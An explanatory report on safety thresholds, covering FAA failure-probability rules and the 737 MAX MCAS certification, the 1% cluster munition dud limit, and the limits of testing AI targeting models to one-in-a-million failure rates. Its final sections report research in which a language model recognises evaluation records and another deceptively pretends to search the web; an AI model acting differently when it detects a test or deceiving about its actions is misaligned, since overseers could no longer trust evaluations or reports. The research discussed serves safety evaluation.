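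Engineers calculate the probability of a failure during a flight of typical length and divide it by the number of hours. Suppose a fault can occur only during landing, with a chance of one in 100 million per flight. An aircraft that typically flies for ten hours would meet the one-in-a-billion limit, but one that typically flies for one hour would exceed it by a factor of ten, although passengers face the same risk on each landing.

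The one-in-a-billion figure is also less strict than it sounds for a large fleet. If airlines flew 5,000 aircraft of one type for 3,000 hours a year over 25 years, they would log 375 million hours. A failure condition at the limit would have a 31% chance of occurring at least once in that time. Yet the FAA wants evidence that nobody should expect a catastrophic failure during the life of the type. Its guidance gives this verbal standard priority over the number, so a manufacturer that meets the number can still fall short if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

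### From minor to catastrophic

Engineers first decide how bad each failure condition would be. Its severity then determines the highest permitted probability and how rigorously the manufacturer must develop any software involved:

| Severity | Possible effects | Highest average probability per flight hour | Usual software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 | D |
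| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

Under the Pentagon's risk matrix, a sufficiently senior official can accept any combination of severity and probability. The FAA's chart, by contrast, has an area marked "Unacceptable". A manufacturer can petition for an exemption from the FAA's rules, but normally has to do so in public.

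The strictest rule is that no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. If losing one valve would bring down the aircraft, the manufacturer needs a backup even if the valve fails only once in ten billion hours. The FAA makes an exception for failures so implausible that any experienced person would rule them out, but it doesn't let manufacturers use probabilities to show that a failure qualifies.

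The FAA also treats several failures as one if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. Two computers running the same flawed program do not count as backups for each other. If this rule applied to 10,000 drones that share an AI model, a misidentification by all of them would count as a single failure, and the manufacturer would have to show that something other than the model could contain it.

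A backup is useless if it has already broken without anyone noticing. Manufacturers must eliminate such hidden failures where practical. Otherwise, one acceptable approach is to keep the chance that the backup is already broken to one in 1,000. If the main part then fails once in a million hours, both will be broken about once in a billion hours. The British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 had a hidden failure in its identification system, which had stopped working without any warning in the cockpit.

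### Why software gets a level of rigour

Like the Pentagon, the FAA does not rely on a failure probability for software. Valves wear out, so engineers can measure how often they fail, but a programming mistake can stay hidden until particular conditions trigger it.

The FAA therefore asks for development assurance, a planned effort to find and correct errors in a system's requirements, design and code. The worse the possible consequences, the more work the manufacturer must do. The main software standard, DO-178C, has 26 objectives for level D and 71 for level A. At level A, testers must exercise every decision in the program and show that each condition within a decision can change its result.

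A software assurance level reflects how carefully people built the software, and nobody can convert it into a failure rate. The best evidence for the method is the long safety record of airliners that depend on such software. The method's weak point is the requirements, because even a perfectly written program will carry out a bad requirement. This happened on the 737 MAX, where the software did what Boeing had designed it to do.

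### How Boeing classified MCAS

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which made the nose rise too easily in some steep manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

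Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", so the limit was one activation per 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times looser than the limit for a catastrophic failure. The classification also allowed Boeing to rely on one sensor, because the rule against designs in which a single failure can cause the hazard applies only to catastrophic hazards.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, reported in September 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and correct it immediately. Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail, but did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude. The FAA's guidance at the time allowed such assumptions, so Boeing could rate the hazard "major" without breaking a rule.

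Boeing had evidence against its assumption. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator in 2012 and found the result catastrophic.

In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing the change to the FAA. Some FAA test pilots and flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers said they did not.

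### Two crews with the same fault

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX with a faulty sensor took off from Bali. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit and helped the crew, who switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely in Jakarta. The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. They countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

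The FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond. In December its staff estimated that, without a fix, the flaw could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX just after take-off, and the MCAS software pushed the nose down. The crew switched off the motor that MCAS used to move the tail, but at high speed they couldn't move the tail by hand. When they switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board. China and the European Union grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did.

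An expected 15 crashes was far more than the FAA would have accepted in a new design. Once airlines were flying the aircraft, enforcing the threshold meant grounding hundreds of them, and the agency hesitated. The Pentagon had been similarly reluctant to act on the older nuclear bombs already on its aircraft.

### What the FAA had left to Boeing

The FAA authorises some manufacturers' employees to check on its behalf that a design meets the rules. At first it delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the inspector general. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess it independently.

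The FAA has practical reasons to delegate certification work. Its acting head told the Senate in March 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Boeing's engineers also knew the aircraft far better than FAA officials could. But Boeing paid and promoted the people who approved its work for the FAA, and it wanted to deliver the aircraft on time.

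Congress tightened the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems. The FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and must check a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before delegating decisions about critical features. By then Boeing had redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and act only once each time they showed too steep an angle.

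The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised the binding regulation. The accompanying guidance implements the 2020 law's instruction to document failure modes and pilots' response times clearly. Manufacturers that rely on a pilot's action should verify that pilots will notice the warning and can respond in time. They should consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and may need simulator or flight tests for complicated cases.

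The standard still has a weakness, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a crew error. If the warning is recognisable and the response isn't too much work, engineers may assume that the crew will respond correctly. They then treat the pilot as a safeguard that never fails, although the two Lion Air crews had shown how differently pilots can respond to the same fault.

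### Classifying the hazard sets the limit

MCAS could be approved without changing the one-in-a-billion standard because Boeing classified an MCAS failure as less than catastrophic, so a looser limit applied. Whoever classifies a hazard therefore has much of the power to set the threshold, even when a public body has written all the numerical limits.

A supplier of military AI could do the same. Suppose a government limited wrongful attacks by autonomous weapons to one in a million but set no limit for software that advises an officer. A developer could add an approval button and call its product advisory. If the officer only rubber-stamped its targets, as one Israeli officer said he did with Lavender's, the software would in practice select who was killed, but the limit would not apply to it.

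The obvious remedy is to have someone other than the developer classify the hazard. That person also needs to know how the system works, since the FAA's engineers could not question a change to MCAS that they had not heard about. For software that recommends targets, testers could add known false targets to the list during exercises and count how many the officers reject. The classification would then depend on a measured rate of human error instead of an assumption that officers will be attentive.

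### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation regulators are applying these rules to machine learning cautiously. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance for AI that assists a person or acts under a person's full oversight. EASA will initially accept no learned components at levels A or B, which rules them out for functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Models trained on unlabelled data can go no higher than level D. EASA attributes these limits to a lack of operating experience and of accepted ways to show compliance, and will revisit them as experience grows.

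Engineers learn little about a neural network from some of the usual software checks. Testers of an ordinary program measure how much of its code their tests have exercised. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that one test case can achieve 100% coverage of a neural network, because every input exercises all of the network to some degree. EASA's alternative, learning assurance, examines whether the training data were correct and representative and how well the model performs on data it was not trained on.

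The FAA is proceeding one project at a time. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* requires evidence that AI is safe before anyone uses it in aviation. An early project was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. The network is at level D because it only gives advice, which the pilot can ignore. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the FAA agreed on what evidence would show compliance but did not relax its safety requirements. The FAA's first approvals will cover only models that do not keep learning in service.

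An international committee is also drafting a common standard. Its first edition, scheduled for mid-2026, covers only levels C and D, because members had not agreed on initial guidance for A and B. The FAA has objected that the draft concentrates on how engineers develop a model. The agency wants evidence about the finished product, including its expected error and how confident engineers can be in its outputs. The FAA's approach is more useful for enforcing a risk threshold, since a carefully trained classifier may still mistake one ambulance in 50 for a truck.

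European rules are further along but unfinished. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, based on its 2024 guidance. It planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). In June 2026, it published draft guidance on models that learn by trial and error and on systems that operate with a remote human or no human, with comments due by 12 August (EASA 2026, consultation notice). The draft explores how such systems might work but does not approve any.

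In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) also warned that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" to make a system safe, and suggested asking whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions. The roles given to the Patriot crews of 2003 and the 737 MAX pilots were less realistic in practice than they had looked on paper.

A mistake by software that selects people to attack can kill, so that software would probably belong at level A or B on the civil scale. EASA's 2024 guidance accepts no machine learning at those levels. An official who approves a weapon that uses machine learning to select people is therefore accepting a kind of evidence that European regulators do not yet accept for comparably dangerous functions in an airliner.

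### What does not carry over to war

The FAA's guidance includes accepted probabilities for environmental factors and flight conditions. If a fault matters only in weather that an aircraft meets on one flight in 1,000, engineers can include that probability in their calculation. A drone's designer can't safely do so, because an enemy can create those conditions on purpose. The FAA expressly excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts from the external events that its method covers.

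Airline passengers are not targets, so everyone agrees that a crash is a failure, and investigators normally recover the wreckage and publish what they find. A weapon that kills someone may have worked as intended, and if nobody outside the armed force can check, a wrongful attack may never be counted in the failure rate. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, while drone operators are usually far from the people the drone might kill by mistake.

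Refusing approval also does more harm in war. When regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, airlines lost money and cancelled flights, but passengers could travel in other aircraft. Soldiers may have no second defence against a missile, so an interceptor that falls far short of airline safety standards can still be worth having.

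## The one per cent failure limit for cluster munitions

Cluster munitions are bombs, shells and rockets that open in the air and scatter dozens or hundreds of small explosives, called submunitions or bomblets. Some bomblets fail to explode when they land and can kill people years later. In 2008 the Pentagon promised that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left less than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. It dropped the promise in 2017, about 13 months before the deadline. Congress wrote the same figure into its limits on exports. More than 100 countries agreed to ban most cluster munitions whatever their failure rate.

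### What the duds do

Unexploded bomblets are small, numerous and hard to find. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress, cites a Red Cross estimate that 9 million to 27 million of them remained in Laos after the American bombing of the 1960s and 1970s. They have caused more than 10,000 civilian casualties there. In Afghanistan in 2001, some American bomblets were the same colour and size as the food packets US aircraft were also dropping.

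Armies value cluster munitions because a few can hit troops or vehicles spread over a wide area. US officials also argue that without them, armies would fire many more ordinary shells and destroy more buildings. But soldiers have their own reason to want fewer duds, because duds get in the way of the army that fired them.

In a worked example from the Defense Science Board's *Munitions System Reliability* (2005), one launcher fires 12 rockets with 644 bomblets each. If 1% fail, 77 duds remain. If six launchers fire two volleys each and 5% fail, about 4,600 duds remain across three square kilometres, and a 300-person team would need about five years to clear them. A 1% failure rate would cut the number of duds to about 930, but the team would still have to search the whole area.

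The 1% limit applies to each bomblet, so it doesn't restrict how many an army fires. US and British forces used about two million in the first three weeks of the 2003 Iraq war. A 1% failure rate would still have left about 20,000 duds.

The limit also doesn't cover people killed by bomblets that work. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the campaigners' annual survey, counts 1,063 people killed or injured by cluster munitions in 2025. Attacks caused 946 of these casualties and leftover bomblets caused 117. Most of the casualties were in Ukraine.

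### The 2001 target

Defence Secretary William Cohen set the first figure in January 2001, after the use of cluster munitions in Kosovo and Southwest Asia had left a worrying number of duds. He wanted at least 99% of the bomblets in future weapons to work. *A Viewpoint from OSD* (Melita, 2001), a Pentagon official's briefing to fuze engineers, gives the reasons as more effective weapons and greater safety for US troops, peacekeepers and civilians.

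Melita also explained that Cohen chose 99% because nobody had the technology to reach 100%. The figure was therefore based on what engineers thought they could build, rather than on a judgement about how many deaths were tolerable.

Cohen's policy had large gaps. It covered only weapons that entered full production from 2005 onwards, and the Pentagon did not intend to refit its existing stock. New weapons that exceeded the one per cent limit could still get a waiver, according to Human Rights Watch's *Time to Take Stock*. The policy also accepted that fewer bomblets might work in real terrain and weather, where civilians would encounter the failures.

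### The 2008 promise

In June 2008 Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, issued a stricter policy that covered the use of old weapons as well as the purchase of new ones. After 2018, US forces would be allowed to use only cluster munitions that left less than 1% of their bomblets unexploded, and no official could waive the rule. Until then, using a less reliable weapon required the approval of a combatant commander, one of the senior officers who run US operations in a region.

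The Pentagon announced the policy in July, weeks after other governments agreed the text of a treaty banning cluster munitions. It presented the new standard as a way to protect civilians without giving up a useful weapon. In a cable reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2008), the State Department justified the ten-year delay by saying that replacements would take time to develop and buy.

The promise affected what the armed services bought. In December 2008 the Army decided to stop buying a rocket warhead whose bomblets failed up to 5% of the time, and it later bought replacement warheads without bomblets. The Air Force acquired a cluster bomb that met the limit. US forces also largely stopped using cluster munitions. The Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* (2020) reports that their only known use after the 2003 invasion of Iraq was one attack in Yemen in 2009.

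### Why tests and battlefields gave different rates

Some manufacturers claimed that 2% to 5% of their bomblets failed, while specialists who cleared battlefields often reported 10% to 30%. The gap is unlikely to be due to too little testing, because firing 10,000 bomblets with a 1% failure rate would produce about 100 duds, enough for a good estimate.

Test conditions differ from those in war. The Pentagon tests samples from new batches and from storage. It normally tests stored munitions on ground that suits them, such as hard desert soil. In war a bomblet may land in mud, catch in a tree or hit the ground at an angle that doesn't set off its fuze. It may also have spent decades in a depot.

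The people who counted duds had different information and interests. Manufacturers and the armed services knew how many bomblets they had fired in a test, but both wanted the weapon to pass. Clearance teams saw the battlefield, but they might not know how many bomblets had landed there, and they worked where duds were a problem. The Defense Science Board dismissed most outside estimates as unscientific, but it had no better figure because, as it admitted, the Pentagon had no systematic way to measure failure rates in combat.

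Gates's policy left each armed service to verify the failure rate of its own cluster munitions, including after combat. Since US forces hardly used them, the services had little opportunity to do so.

A more sensitive fuze would leave fewer duds but might also go off in a soldier's hands, so engineers who lower the dud rate must also check that the fuze meets the Pentagon's limits on early explosions.

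An AI target classifier could have the same gap between its error rates in testing and in combat. Its combat errors would also be harder to count than duds, which remain on the ground, because someone would have to investigate whether each person killed was a soldier.

### The 2017 reversal

On 30 November 2017, Deputy Defence Secretary Patrick Shanahan replaced Gates's policy. Commanders may now approve weapons that exceed the 1% failure limit "in extreme situations", and this permission has no end date. The Pentagon will keep its old stock until it has enough replacements. New weapons must either meet the limit or have "advanced features" that reduce the danger from duds.

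The two main reasons in Shanahan's memo were that potential enemies had become more capable and that years of tight budgets had left too little money for replacements. He and the US commander in the Pacific also argued that the United States needed the weapons in case of war with North Korea, which could send large numbers of troops and tanks across the border. Ryan Boone, an analyst quoted in the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Pentagon Eases Restrictions on Cluster Munitions*, said that keeping the deadline would have created a "self-imposed capability gap".

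The military argument is reasonable. If North Korean troops were about to overrun a city, a commander might save more civilians by using unreliable bomblets than by running out of shells. The budget argument is weaker, because the Pentagon had nine years' notice and helped decide how much to spend on replacements. In 2005 the Defense Science Board had already called research funding for munitions "chronically inadequate". The limit was a weak constraint because the Pentagon could underfund the work needed to meet it, then cite the shortfall as a reason to drop it.

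Senator Patrick Leahy, a long-standing critic of cluster munitions, said the Pentagon could not be relied on to keep its commitment, according to the Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*.

### The export limit and the shells for Ukraine

Congress had restricted exports before Gates signed his policy. A spending law for 2008 allowed transfers only of cluster munitions that met the 1% standard, and Congress included similar limits in later laws, up to at least March 2024. The 2010 version requires the weapon to meet the standard "across the range of intended operational environments", which is stricter than passing a test on hard sand. The buyer must also agree not to use the weapon where civilians are known to be present or normally live.

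On 7 July 2023, the Biden administration announced that it would send Ukraine cluster shells for its artillery. The United States could not make ordinary shells fast enough, and Ukraine was in the middle of a counteroffensive. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief, said that less than 2.35% of the bomblets failed, a ceiling more than twice the legal limit of 1%. The figure was based on five Pentagon tests between 1998 and 2020.

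The administration bypassed the limit using section 614 of the Foreign Assistance Act, which lets a president provide aid regardless of certain other laws if doing so is important to US security. Secretary of State Antony Blinken, acting for President Biden, used it to authorize up to $122 million in aid. The State Department told Congress that the export limit would otherwise have applied to the shells. Less than a week after the announcement, the House of Representatives rejected a ban on the transfers by 276 votes to 147. The administration used the same power for several more shipments in 2024.

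Kahl did not say how many shells the United States would send. For a sense of scale, suppose it sent 100,000 shells with 80 bomblets each:

| Failure rate | Where the figure comes from | Duds left behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Export limit | 80,000 |
| 2.35% | Upper figure from Pentagon tests | 188,000 |
| 10% to 30% | Clearance specialists' reports on cluster munitions generally | 800,000 to 2.4 million |

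The choice between test and field figures matters more here than the difference between 1% and 2.35%. Ukraine promised to keep the shells out of cities, record where it fired them and clear those areas first after the war. Keeping these promises could reduce deaths whatever the true failure rate was. Ukraine was also firing on its own territory, where its citizens would live with the duds, so its government had more reason to be careful than an army fighting abroad would have.

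### A treaty without a percentage

In 2007 a group of governments led by Norway gave up on slow talks within an existing UN weapons convention and began negotiating separately. They adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in May 2008, and it took effect in August 2010. Its members may not use, make, acquire, transfer or stockpile cluster munitions, and must clear leftover bomblets from their land.

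The treaty's main exception depends on a weapon's design. A weapon is exempt if it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions and each one weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and attack a single target, and can both destroy and deactivate itself electronically. The German SMArt 155 artillery shell falls outside the ban, although the United States would call it a cluster munition.

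The definition says the features are meant to avoid indiscriminate effects over a wide area and the danger from duds. A limit on the failure rate would have addressed only the duds. Campaigners also distrusted the reported rates. Mark Hiznay of Human Rights Watch said in Common Dreams' *Cluster Bomb Treaty's Moral Force May Deter US* (2008) that manufacturers might reach 1% in a laboratory, but that failure rates in the field were always higher than claimed. The negotiators' choice of features is consistent with this argument, since an inspector can count and weigh submunitions without relying on test results.

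A design rule can still leave the failure rate unlimited. Self-destruct devices sometimes fail, and the treaty sets no limit on how often. It also counts a sensor that picks out a target as a safety feature, without limiting how often the sensor may pick the wrong one. A cap on the number of attacks a drone may make would have the same weakness, because it would leave the error rate of each attack unknown.

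### Withdrawals and current US policy

Lithuania became the first country to leave the convention on 6 March 2025, six months after it gave formal notice. Its defence minister had argued that a country preparing to defend itself should not announce which weapons it would refuse to use. No other member has left, and Vanuatu joined in September 2025, bringing the membership to 112. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any member since governments adopted the convention. Handicap International reports that members have destroyed 179 million submunitions.

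In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Russia cast the only other vote against it. Human Rights Watch's *US Cluster Munitions Plan a Deadly Regression* (2026) cites media reports that the Pentagon has signed a deal worth at least $210 million for Israeli-made cluster shells. If the 2017 policy still applies, those shells must meet the 1% limit or have the "advanced features".

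In August 2026 the State Department notified Congress of a plan to move nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine. One of the companies involved is from Bulgaria, a party to the treaty. A researcher quoted in The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) said the campaigners' monitors could not verify allegations that Israel, the United States or both used cluster munitions in Iran in 2026.

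### How long each limit lasted

The Pentagon's own limit was the easiest to remove. A deputy secretary ended it with a memo before it had ever forced the Pentagon to go without a weapon. Because of the ten-year delay, the officials who signed the promise had to give up little themselves and left that burden to their successors. Still, the limit changed what the Army bought, so even a limit that is later repealed can have some lasting effect.

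Congress's limit survived longer, perhaps partly because a president could waive it without repealing it. Gates's rule allowed no waivers, so when the Pentagon wanted an exception, it scrapped the rule. To waive Congress's limit, the Biden administration had to notify Congress, state a maximum value and give its reasons, and the limit still applied to other exports. But a limit that is waived repeatedly for the same war does little to protect the people living there.

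The treaty has held best among its members, partly because the countries most likely to want cluster munitions never joined, including the United States, Russia, China and several of Russia's neighbours. Lithuania left when it came to think it might need them. The treaty's record is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a ban would restrain a country that expected to fight.

A ban is also easier to enforce than a percentage limit. Investigators can identify a cluster munition from its fragments, as Human Rights Watch did after a Russian missile struck outside a Ukrainian hospital in February 2022. To show that an army had broken a 1% limit, they would need to know how many bomblets it had fired and find nearly all the duds.

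## Whether a one-in-a-million failure rate can be shown for an AI model

Firing 10,000 bomblets is enough to check a 1% dud rate. Checking a limit of one wrongful attack in a million takes about three million trials with no failures. Testers could run that many trials in a simulator but not with real attacks, and the simulated results would be reliable only to the extent that the simulator resembles a real war. No practical amount of testing could confirm a much lower failure rate.

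### Three million trials without a failure

Before a test starts, someone has to define what counts as a trial and what counts as a failure. The trials must be a fair sample of real conditions of use, and testers must be able to recognise a failure. They must also decide how sure they want to be of the result, because a bad model can pass a short test by luck.

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, testers need enough trials that a model failing at exactly that rate would get through only 5% of the time:

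(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p.

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million takes just under three million independent trials with no failures. The same calculation gives about 300 trials for one in 100 and three billion for one in a billion.

A test that allows one failure needs about 4.7 million trials for the same confidence. A model with a true failure rate of one in ten million would still have a 26% chance of failing the stricter test, which allows no failures in three million trials. A developer therefore needs a model with a failure rate far below the limit to be fairly sure of passing.

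The time this takes depends on the unit. Take again the fleet of 10,000 drones that each make 100 decisions a day, of which one in 1,000 leads to an attack:

| One in a million per... | Failure-free operation needed | Time for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| decision | 3 million decisions | 3 days |
| drone per day | 3 million drone-days | 300 days |
| attack | 3 million attacks | 8 years |
| drone per year | 3 million drone-years | 300 years |
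| whole fleet per year | 3 million fleet-years | 3 million years |

A simulator can run trials faster than a fleet, but a person or a program still has to judge each result. At one minute per trial, one person would need about 25 working years to judge three million trials. Software can judge them instead if the simulator records which vehicles are hostile, but that software must itself be correct.

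These figures also hold only if the trials are independent. Testers learn little about the next truck from three million pictures of the same 100 trucks. If one trigger could make the whole fleet fail at once, testers would need 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a failure to be 95% confident that the trigger occurs on fewer than one day in 10,000. Flying more drones would not shorten the test, because they would all be flying on the same days.

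Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, propose that agencies define acceptable failure rates before testing and then compare the results with them. This would stop officials from measuring a rate first and then deciding that it is good enough. The acceptable rates would vary with the sensitivity of the use, and could be 0% for some uses, such as warfighting. For now, they would be used to identify clearly intolerable results rather than as a strict threshold.

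No finite test can show that a model's true failure rate is 0%. A model with no failures in 1,000 trials may still have a true failure rate of one in 400. "No failures in testing" is a usable rule only if the official who writes it also specifies how many trials the testers must run.

### Why engineers cannot test for much lower rates

In 1993 two papers explained why testing could not establish the failure rates that regulators wanted for the most critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. One copy would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

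The two NASA researchers did not claim that all software is untestable. They called rates between one in 1,000 and one in ten million per hour "moderate", a range that includes one in a million per drone-hour. A thousand drones could fly the necessary three million hours in about four months, which would be expensive but possible. Testers can measure even lower rates if a system acts rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough for the one-in-a-billion requirement. Software that steers an aircraft handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers can't speed it up in this way.

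Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by considering what a failure-free record proves. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, it has only an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. Anyone who concludes after such a test that the program will probably run for a million hours without failing must have believed that before the test began.

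Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as a program improves, because the frequent faults show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the time between failures less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so testers can't assume that the program's good record from before the fix still applies.

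Engineers of fuzes and nuclear warheads estimate very low failure rates by multiplying the failure rates of independent safeguards. The software equivalent is to have several teams write the same program and use the majority output. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment that ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because the teams had found the same problems difficult.

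Testing can also miss the tendency of two versions to fail together. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, both would fail together about once in ten billion hours. The true rate might be once in ten million hours, and a test lasting 100 years would probably not reveal the difference. An armed force that uses a second AI model to check the first has the same problem.

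Computers have since become much cheaper, and when Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they accepted that engineers could now simulate very long tests. Their doubts were now about whether the simulator was faithful and whether the software that judged the results could be trusted. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Where the evidence falls short, they wrote, society can still choose a looser requirement, but it should treat that as a "socio-political" decision about acceptable risk instead of stretching the technical evidence.

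Safety claims often seem to go further than their evidence supports. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that the expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents "are so often wrong". For example, officials underestimated the risk from some nuclear warheads for years.

### What learned models add

A test result applies only to the conditions tested. This limit matters more for learned models because they can perform badly in unfamiliar conditions. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) gives the example of a target-recognition system that excels in clear weather and fails in fog. One author works for the US Air Force and the other for the National Intelligence University.

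Suppose a classifier wrongly attacks one vehicle in ten million in clear air and one in 1,000 in smoke, and that 1% of the vehicles it meets in war are in smoke. Its overall rate is then about one in 100,000, ten times a one-in-a-million limit. If all three million trials took place in clear air, the classifier would have a 74% chance of passing without a failure. If 1% of the trials had smoke, testers could expect about 30 failures.

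Testers can add smoke to their tests once they have thought of it, but it is hard to know whether their list of conditions is complete. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) calls confirming the range of conditions in which a system can safely work "an open research question".

An average failure rate means even less when an enemy can trigger failures on purpose. Testers could instead measure how long a skilled team takes to find a pattern that fools the classifier. That would be useful, but it measures effort, which nobody can convert into a probability to compare with a one-in-a-million limit.

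Test results may no longer hold once a model is updated. Browne and Bailey write that retraining a model on new data can make a system that was ready for use "un-ready". Hegseth's 30-day target for adopting new commercial models leaves time to repeat three million automated trials but hardly any for field trials.

General-purpose models can also recognise tests, which a simple image classifier can't do. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave the company's GPT-5.2 model records of conversations and tasks and asked it which were tests. It identified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests, and labelled about 5% of real conversations as tests. The model seemed to recognise the tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

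If a model behaves better when it detects a test, three million trials without a failure may show only how it behaves in tests. The OpenAI researchers largely removed the clues that a model was being tested by building their tests from real conversations. That would be harder for a weapon, because testers cannot put real civilians in front of an armed drone and would have to use dummies, which a capable model might recognize.

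### Estimating failures that are too rare to see

Since 2025, researchers have developed ways to estimate rare failures from far fewer trials. The method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is based on the fact that a language model can answer the same question differently each time. A question that usually gets a safe answer might get a dangerous one once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, estimate this probability for each question in a small test set, then measure how fast it rises among the riskiest questions.

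Engineers use similar mathematics to estimate the worst flood in 1,000 years from a few decades of river levels. The researchers put each probability on a special logarithmic scale, on which the most extreme values tend to fall along a straight line. They fit a line to the ten riskiest questions and extend it to predict the probability for the riskiest question in a much larger set.

Researchers tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 questions to predict the highest risk from any of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Without the method, a developer who saw no failures in 900 questions might have assumed there would be none in 90,000.

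The forecasts extended to at most 1,000 times the size of the test set, and the researchers had only about 100,000 questions per substance to check them against. They also assumed that questions in real use would be like those in the test and that attackers would not adapt, and neither assumption is safe in war.

OpenAI's method stays closer to real use. Williams and colleagues took conversations users had with an older model, removed the last answer and had a new model write it instead. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across several releases. Most of their forecasts were within a factor of two to five of what the released models later did.

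The researchers' least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It concerned a mild form of deception in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. They predicted about two cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual figure was 35. They also acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

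Other researchers deliberately make failures more common and then correct for the change. In the same way, someone who knows exactly how a die is loaded can roll it to estimate how often a fair die gives ten sixes in a row. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to make it less safe, samples its answers and reweights them. But the altered model may fail in different ways from the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that an estimate can collapse if the search misses some of the ways the real model fails.

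*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate rare failure rates without altering the model. The researchers let the model begin many answers, use its internal signals to see which are heading towards a failure, and use more of their computing power on those.

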